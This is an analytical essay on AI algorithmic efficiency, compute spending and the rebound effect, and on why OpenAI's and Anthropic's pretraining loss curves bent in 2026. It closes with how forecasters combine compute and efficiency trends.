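Optimizers are the best-tested case. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that Muon's advantage over AdamW was greatest in models with 130 million parameters and shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported a steady advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when researchers adjusted the learning rate and a related setting correctly as the model grew. With a less suitable rule for adjusting them, the advantage fell below 1.1 times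 at the largest size. Poor tuning may therefore explain why some gains seem to fade with scale.

Two studies of the Muon optimizer leave the question open, though neither shows its gain growing with model size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified Muon gave a speedup of 20 to 30% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 10% for ordinary Muon. The modified version's advantage grew with longer training, and it was still ahead at 8 billion parameters. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that ordinary Muon's advantage in pretraining loss narrows as models get larger, for the same number of tokens per parameter. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models also did better after fine-tuning, partly because they forgot less of what they had learned.

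Data filtering can even become harmful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filters which help when compute is scarce eventually do worse than no filter, because they remove text that a model trained with more compute could have learned from. The experiments covered situations where compute is plentiful and data is scarce, which is increasingly the position of the leading developers.

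The efficiency gain from mixture of experts seems to increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimated a 7x gain at 1e22 FLOP and another that estimated 20x at 1e20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain increased with compute. The estimates are too inconsistent to give a reliable figure, since the larger one is for the smaller run, but together the studies suggest that the transformer wasn't the last important scale-dependent innovation.

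The broadest experiment is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two using between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

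These two gains also overlap. Their product is 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, or 1.57 times a year. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the result leaves out the switch to transformers, the biggest change that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The result fits their finding that other changes to the model add little at small scale.

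Patel and Han warn that their results may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal, while large models can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Some algorithmic improvements, however, mainly keep very large runs from failing and would bring little benefit at 1e19 FLOP. The relative contributions of data and algorithms could therefore be quite different in the largest runs.

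### What small developers gain

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers far more than small ones. They estimate a total gain of about 20 times at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32 times they expect from ten years of Moore's law.

That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of small developers today. One H100 running at 40% of its capacity does 1e16 FLOP in 25 seconds. At nanochat's price of about $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys about 5e20 FLOP. If the fitted curves hold that far, even a 2017-style transformer is several hundred times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. Small developers have already had this large gain from the transformer, and it will not grow unless their budgets buy more compute.

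For a small developer who trains from scratch, the relevant rate is the efficiency gain at a fixed, modest level of compute. Patel and Han's 1.57 times a year is the most direct estimate, and the nanochat figure of about 1.9 is similar. Over five years, 1.57 times a year compounds to about 10-fold, while the usual rate of 2.8 times a year compounds to about 170-fold. A forecaster who applies the usual rate to a developer with a small, fixed budget could therefore overestimate the gain by a factor of nearly 20.

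Leaders get an extra benefit whenever a new scale-dependent method arrives. In the example with exponents of 0.075 and 0.1, effective compute measured against the old method grows as C^(4/3), so fivefold growth in physical compute is equivalent to 8.5-fold growth under the old method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats this benefit as equivalent to faster growth in the leaders' investment. In that model, small developers still catch up in the long run if the whole field shares some progress. They could catch up much more slowly if the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

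Small developers are also badly placed to find such methods. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research suggesting that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and test. Promising results from small runs can also be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

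Data on released models is less discouraging for developers of small models. Mertens and colleagues found that all the major developers got more from their compute than small developers did, but that companies building larger models were not more efficient than those building smaller ones. If anything they were less efficient, though the relationship was not statistically significant. The most efficient small models often come from large companies, which can use their bigger models to help train them. An independent developer can get some of this benefit from open models and from public datasets that stronger models helped to filter or write. For a developer with that help, the catch-up rate of 10 to 20 times a year is a better guide than 1.57, as long as someone else keeps training the larger models.

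## Do cheaper models lead to less spending on compute?

So far they haven't. Companies have kept spending more on compute even as the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Cheaper models would reduce total spending only if customers didn't want much more of what models can do, which may already be true for some simple uses.

### The rebound effect

Suppose a company pays $1 each for a million tasks a month. The price falls tenfold, to $0.10, and the company finds so many new uses that it buys 30 million tasks a month. Its monthly spending triples, from $1 million to $3 million. If it had bought only 5 million tasks, its spending would have halved.

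Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption of a resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. If the elasticity ε is constant and the price falls by a factor of k, use rises by a factor of k^ε and spending changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). For a tenfold fall in price:

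| Elasticity | Rise in use | Change in spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls 68% |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | Rises 26% |
| 1.48 | 30 times | Triples |

Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Physical compute can rise faster than spending, because cheaper chips usually account for part of a price fall. If better algorithms made the tasks in the example 5 times cheaper and better chips made them another 2 times cheaper, running 30 times as many tasks would take 6 times as many FLOP.

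A rebound this large is unusual. *Carbon Connect* (2024) cites research estimating rebound effects of 10 to 40%, so 60 to 90% of the expected energy savings remain.

### How strongly does demand respond to price?

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give the most careful estimate for language models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several providers often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so they could compare prices while holding the model constant. They found a price elasticity of 1.11.

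That is just high enough for spending to rise when prices fall, but it includes customers who switched providers without using more in total. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so Demirer and colleagues doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Estimates for ordinary cloud computing fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one of 1.2 for 2013 and a more recent one of about 0.5.

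Demand for a single model can be a misleading guide to how total demand responds to price, as a sale in summer 2026 shows. For 19 days, OpenRouter discounted two smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, by up to 90% and 60%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, more than enough to outweigh the price cuts. But about three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share of all tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total use of the site can't have grown by more than about 15%. When the sale ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined use rose by another 38% over the next six days. Both models were weeks old, so some of the growth probably had little to do with price.

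The long-run response could be much stronger, because companies need time to build products around a cheaper model. They also tend to switch to better models as prices fall. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid roughly the same average price per token throughout 2025, although the price of any fixed level of performance fell steeply. Customers had moved to better models, so spending grew about as fast as the number of tokens.

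### Why a better algorithm can lead to a larger training run

A developer whose methods become three times as efficient could train the same model with a third of the compute. Whether that is the most profitable choice depends on how much more a better model is worth. Suppose a model's value is v × √(gC), where C is physical compute, g is algorithmic efficiency and v is a constant. If each unit of compute costs p, the developer's profit is highest at

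C = g × v² / (4p²)

so tripling g triples the best amount of compute to buy. Other assumptions about value give different answers:

| How value depends on effective compute | Best physical compute after efficiency triples |
| --- | --- |
| Value doubles whenever effective compute quadruples (the formula above) | 3 times as much |
| Every doubling of effective compute adds the same value | Unchanged |
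| Value rises only as loss falls, with α = 0.15 | 13% less |

In the first case, the better algorithm raises the return on each extra unit of compute. In the last case, it uses up some of the easiest improvements, so extra compute is worth less. A developer can't determine which case applies from scaling laws alone, because those laws predict loss, not revenue.

Competition pushes developers toward larger runs. If a new method becomes public, rivals will use it too, and a developer who uses it only to cut costs may end up with the worst model on the market. Some methods give leading developers more reason to scale up than others. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* predicts that DeepSeek-V3's changes to attention and to its mixture of experts will improve even the largest runs, while distillation will mostly help more developers match existing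 models.

Cheaper models can also replace other things that companies buy, above all labor. Epoch AI notes that wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If AI could do all human work, spending on compute could rise about 100-fold as a share of GDP.

### When efficiency would reduce spending

Demand may not always grow this way, as the history of computers shows. The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. For decades, spending on computers grew faster than the economy, reaching about 1% of US GDP in 2000. Then its share declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, since a second phone adds little for someone who already has one. If AI stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot and nearly everyone had one, a method that halved the compute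 per answer would roughly halve the total compute used.

Many customers already choose models well below the best available. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of capability, when the best model scored over 0.7. The models translators used scored 0.32 on average, and those programmers used scored 0.51. Demand for translation could therefore level off long before demand for programming.

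*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because longer reasoning keeps improving the answer. This goes too far, because customers will stop paying once a slightly better answer is worth less to them than the extra compute costs. But the argument does give good reason to expect demand for compute to saturate later for difficult work than for simple questions.

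### The DeepSeek test

Investors faced this question in January 2025, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became famous. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which matched Meta's largest Llama model with less than a tenth of the training compute. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

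Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI also expected spending to rise but thought the analogy was poor, because efficiency does reduce total consumption in most modern energy markets. It relied instead on AI's own history, in which spending on compute had grown more than 1,000-fold while efficiency improved 3-fold each year. V3 roughly fit that efficiency trend.

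Spending then rose much further. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in 2024. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because of late deliveries. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

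Spending on chips rose, contrary to the prediction that efficiency would soon reduce it. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, though Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) implies that it did by calling the increase a "Classic Jevons Paradox". Figures from Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to many companies' models, suggest that lower prices were only part of the reason. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while spending by its large corporate customers rose nearly sevenfold. If both figures applied to the same customers, the average price per token fell by about 60%. For that drop alone to explain a 17-fold rise in use, the elasticity would have to be above 3, far higher than any of the estimates above. Better models and new products, such as agents that work for hours, probably account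 for most of the growth.

Capital spending also depends on expectations of future demand, which could turn out to be wrong. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it reported its results. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is about 14 years of spending at its recent rate. Its customers have not made comparable commitments, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins. Because the contracts are so long, a fall in demand would lead to idle chips and lower prices before it reduced spending.

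### Where the savings go

A more efficient training method directly reduces only a small part of a developer's compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for training and research in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models. Final training runs used about 12% of research and development compute at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and Epoch AI found a similar share at OpenAI.

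If OpenAI's share was also 12%, its final runs cost about $600 million. Making them ten times cheaper would have saved $540 million, or 8% of its compute spending. The same method would make experiments cheaper too, but researchers usually lack the chips to test all their ideas, so they would probably run more experiments.

Inference takes a growing share of compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 40% went to running models. While chips are scarce, a provider that halves the compute per answer can easily sell the freed capacity to waiting customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only 3- to 4-fold. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*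 (July 2026), OpenAI credited its own AI with helping to cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and said that meeting demand requires "both more compute and more productive compute".

### American companies and cheap open-weight models

The best current evidence that cheap models are good enough for many uses is that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for 46% of the tokens US businesses used on OpenRouter, according to a July 2026 CNBC investigation cited by Forkast. That is a big change from 2025, when the share of open-weight models from all countries, among all OpenRouter users, rose from 25% to 45% by August, then fell back to 25% by December.

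Counting tokens exaggerates the change in spending. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same capability. At a tenth of the price, open-weight models with 46% of the tokens would receive only about 8% of the spending. OpenRouter also makes it unusually easy to switch models, so its customers may care more about price than most.

Still, cheap models put pressure on the companies that pay for the largest training runs. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links Chinese competition to growing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, but left the price of Sol, its most powerful version, unchanged. Customers who switch to an open-weight model still need chips to run it, so total inference may keep growing. But if the leading companies lose enough revenue,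 they will have less money for training, and efficiency could then reduce spending on frontier models even while total spending on compute rises.

### Did "Green AI" reduce total use?

In the 2019 paper *Green AI*, Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and two colleagues asked researchers to report how much computation a result required, preferably in FLOP, alongside its accuracy. They hoped that making efficiency a goal would reduce AI's environmental impact and let researchers with small budgets take part.

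Efficiency gains slowed the growth in energy use but did not reverse it. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports that Meta found its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites figures for data centers of all kinds, in which the amount of work rose 340% while energy use rose only 20 to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73%.

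OpenAI and other leading developers no longer publish the training compute of their main models, so the reporting that Schwartz and colleagues wanted is now rare where it matters most. There has been more progress towards the wider access they hoped for. For example, nanochat matched GPT-2 for $73.

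## Has pretraining sped up since 2025, and is efficiency the reason?

Pretraining progress at OpenAI has sped up since 2025. The loss of its base models (models that have only been through pretraining) hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. Better efficiency probably explains part of the fall, but OpenAI published the losses without the compute used to train the models, so outsiders can't work out how much. Most likely, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the delayed improvements then reached its models at nearly the same time.

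### OpenAI's loss record

Developers rarely publish the losses of their main models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and that they should use loss as a shared measure when setting safety standards. The post's main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

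These losses are far below 1.8, the minimum in the corrected Chinchilla formula. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and code is more predictable than ordinary web text. A loss of 0.91 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 40% every time, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. The improvement compounds over a long text, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the correct text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

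Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models against release date for METR and fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio at 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. A wide range is reasonable because the steep part of the line covers less than a year of releases.

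OpenAI's base models as a group barely improved after GPT-4. At the slow period's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better because it was larger, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, had a similar loss. The improvement that METR measured began with GPT-5.3.

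### How much compute is the fall worth?

A fall in loss can be converted into effective compute with the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−α), where E is the irreducible part of the loss. To go from 0.91 to 0.76 with GPT-4's methods, OpenAI would have had to multiply its training compute by

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/α)

OpenAI's values for E and α on this test aren't public, so the next table uses illustrative ones. The last two columns divide the result by a guess at how much physical compute grew to get the efficiency gain.

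| E | α | Rise in effective compute | Efficiency gain if physical compute rose 10 times | Efficiency gain if it rose 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 6 times | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 37 times | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 95 times | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9,000 times | 900 | 90 |

E matters so much because it determines how much of GPT-4's loss could still be removed. The newer model removed 16% of GPT-4's reducible loss if E is 0, and 37% if E is 0.5. A gain below 1 would mean that OpenAI's methods had become worse since GPT-4, so the combinations of assumptions that produce one are probably wrong. The others give gains from about 4-fold to 900-fold. The assumed 10-fold or 100-fold growth in physical compute is also a guess, but a plausible one, since xAI had already used about 24 times GPT-4's compute for Grok 4 in 2025.

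OpenAI could settle the question with data it almost certainly has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the calculation with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, matching the newer model with those methods would have taken 1e26 FLOP, so efficiency has risen by a factor of about 3. Some of that gain may exist only at the larger scale. To check, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at the older scale is a factor of 2.5.

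Comparing models with the same loss is even simpler, because it doesn't require a scaling curve. For instance, if OpenAI trained GPT-5.2's base model with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI's efficiency on this test rose fivefold. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make such comparisons easy.

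### Was 2026 fast, or were the years before it slow?

The scaling law also roughly predicts how fast loss should normally fall. Suppose physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91, the four combinations of E and α in the table predict a fall of between 0.05 and 0.22 in the first year. Before February 2026, loss fell by 0.022 a year, less than half the lowest prediction. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, which is within the predicted range.

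The fall in loss over the whole period is not unusually large. If the mathematics model dates from about September 2026, it came three and a half years after GPT-4. Growth of 15-fold a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 13,000 in that time, and all four combinations require less than that. A higher E can reverse this result. With an E of 0.6 and an α of 0.05, the same fall would need more than 500,000 times as much effective compute. The check is not conclusive, but it shows that the sevenfold acceleration doesn't by itself require progress faster than the long-run trends.

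Something did have to change in 2026, though. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute and efficiency would make the curve flatten.

### A two-year delay in scaling

The best explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in the forum thread *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's line. According to gw, GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then make one or more larger runs on chips it already had.

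This would also explain the flat period, when OpenAI put its effort into post-training and cheaper models. Researchers could have kept improving pretraining methods during that time without the improvements showing up in the loss of released models.

The sizes are also about right. Two years of 15-fold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 225, which is enough to produce the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in three of the four combinations in the table. The fourth requires a 9,000-fold rise.

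gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report. The criticism seems fair, because the explanation needs only one unusual event, and there is independent evidence for it. It is still an inference from public remarks, since OpenAI hasn't said how much compute any of these models used. If it is right, a forecaster shouldn't extend the 0.156 line for long, because a backlog of two years can run out only once.

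### Better methods

Catching up would also involve efficiency, since the new models would draw on two years of research. But efficiency gains are hard to separate from scale. As Patel and Han noted, some improvements mainly keep very large runs from failing. If OpenAI's large runs were failing and its researchers fixed the cause, the fix might show almost no efficiency gain in a small experiment, yet allow a much larger model. Either "better algorithms" or "more compute" would accurately describe the result.

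Better data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han found that it mattered more than model design, but their experiments were small and are weak evidence about models as large as OpenAI's.

### Help from AI

AI systems now do a lot of the work of AI research, so they could have contributed, but the timing makes them an unlikely cause of the break in February. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) summarizes charts from OpenAI's report on its own research. Researchers' use of AI coding tools rose by about 900% between July and November 2026, and code per contributor rose about eightfold. Most of that growth came months after loss had begun to fall faster. The number of experiments per researcher had nearly stopped growing.

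Experiments are the better guide to how fast a lab learns about pretraining, and they require chips as well as code. AI could still help researchers choose better experiments, which a count of experiments would miss. AI may also have contributed more to the models from the second half of the year. OpenAI expects the largest effects to come later, and said that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

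### Test data that resembles the training data

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact, partly because the test uses code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models might improve on OpenAI's codebase without improving equally on other text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still produces gains. Gains specific to code would be a real improvement for a company that sells coding tools, but they would overstate the general gain in efficiency.

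Some evidence suggests this effect isn't large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight base models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. Ivanov concluded that the objection about code "doesn't matter much". This supports using loss as a measure, but it doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's own training mix in early 2026. OpenAI could test for that directly by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

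OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model reads the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction, and the differences between models should be more reliable than the losses themselves. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve is an artifact, and a fall in loss this large across several successive models looks real.

### Tokenizer changes

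A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have caused the bend in the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

The correction matters because loss is an average per token. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 has a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Without a correction, the comparison would miss about 0.05 of real progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed, or about 0.016 a year over three years. Adding this to the earlier rate would raise it to 0.038 a year, and the later rate would be about 4 times as fast instead of 7.

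A tokenizer switch could therefore exaggerate the acceleration if it wasn't corrected for, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Measuring loss per character or per byte avoids the problem, and Ivanov used a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

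This supports the idea that OpenAI had a backlog. A company that had kept improving its base models would have had less catching up to do, so its curve should bend less. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic. If the bend in Anthropic's curve is real, something that affected both companies must have contributed, such as a larger supply of chips, better methods or help from AI. We can't tell which from the two curves alone.

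Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he has reservations about using it to limit AI development. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says reinforcement learning produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, so limits on loss would not capture those gains.

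*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two further problems that Anthropic raised with a limit on pretraining. The limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The second problem also matters for forecasting, because if a developer pauses large runs but continues its research, its models can improve abruptly when the runs resume, as OpenAI's may have done in 2026.

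### Capability gains that loss misses

Pretraining loss doesn't capture all differences in capability. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the 22-point gap is comparable to using roughly 30 to 560 times as much compute, since ten times as much compute added between 8 and 15 points within Meta's Llama families. Some of the gap came from longer answers rather than better training.

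Ivanov estimated how much progress of this kind there was across 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. A simple formula predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35 to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss.

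Ivanov isn't sure that this share holds for the leading closed models, and it may well vary over time. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's capability scores rose a lot while loss hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from something other than lower loss.

That may also explain why capability scores didn't jump in 2026. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, METR found no break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a December 5 research note, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that capability depends both on how well the base model predicts text and on how efficiently the model uses a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Most benchmarks let models write as much as they need, so using output tokens more efficiently raises scores without lowering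 loss.

If this is right, one source of progress slowed while the other sped up, and total progress stayed close to its trend. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. Still, a forecaster who added a boost for the faster fall in loss to the existing ECI trend would probably be counting some progress twice.

### When the ECI sped up

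The best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024.

The dates are uncertain, but the change in the ECI came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the new reasoning models, in September 2024, which doesn't fit the usual explanation well. The forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also puts the break in the time horizon at around April. A commenter there suggests that an earlier form of reinforcement learning, which didn't yet produce long reasoning, may have been responsible. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time. Another commenter objects that adding a bend to a line always improves its fit to past data, so a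 better fit doesn't prove that the trend changed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses that objection by fitting eight types of curve to the earlier part of each dataset and measuring how well each one predicted the following six months. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved 2 to 3 times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the data don't establish an exact rate.

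The speed-up may not be general. A fourth index, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works best.

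### One speed-up per company

The blogger nostalgebraist recently separated the ECI record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year. The acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores show no acceleration that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI led for a while after its speed-up, so the trend of the best models was in effect OpenAI's. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

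On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about 2. The difference matters for extrapolation. Suppose two companies each improve by 8 points a year, and each doubles its rate to 16 at a different time. Someone who looks only at the leading company will see two accelerations. If they treat these as successive doublings, they will infer a rate of 32 points a year, although neither company ever improves faster than 16.

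nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one that OpenAI had gone through earlier, from reinforcement learning on reasoning at large scale. METR has instead attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with the research. The similar size of the two speed-ups favors nostalgebraist's reading, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. On the other hand, the data for each company are sparse, and if Claude 3.5 Sonnet already owed its programming skill to reinforcement learning, Anthropic wasn't simply a year and a half late. The method may have needed to reach a certain scale before it changed the slope.

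Part of the apparent speedup may come from a single increase in model size. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores, which has a recent trend of 29 points a year. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration to a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

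## How do forecasters use the two trends, and how well has it worked?

Forecasters usually project compute and efficiency separately, multiply them to get effective compute, and estimate how much effective compute a future capability will need. The best-known early forecast of this kind, from 2020, was fairly close on spending but assumed far too little progress in efficiency, so its central date now looks about 20 years too late. Later forecasts use better growth rates, but their estimates of the effective compute a capability will need are still largely guesswork.

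### The common structure

In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecast that lays out the calculation clearly:

effective compute = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

The capability arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then

years to wait = log(requirement / today's effective compute) / log(g)

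If the requirement is a million times today's effective compute, reaching it would take about 5 years at 15-fold annual growth and about 15 years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

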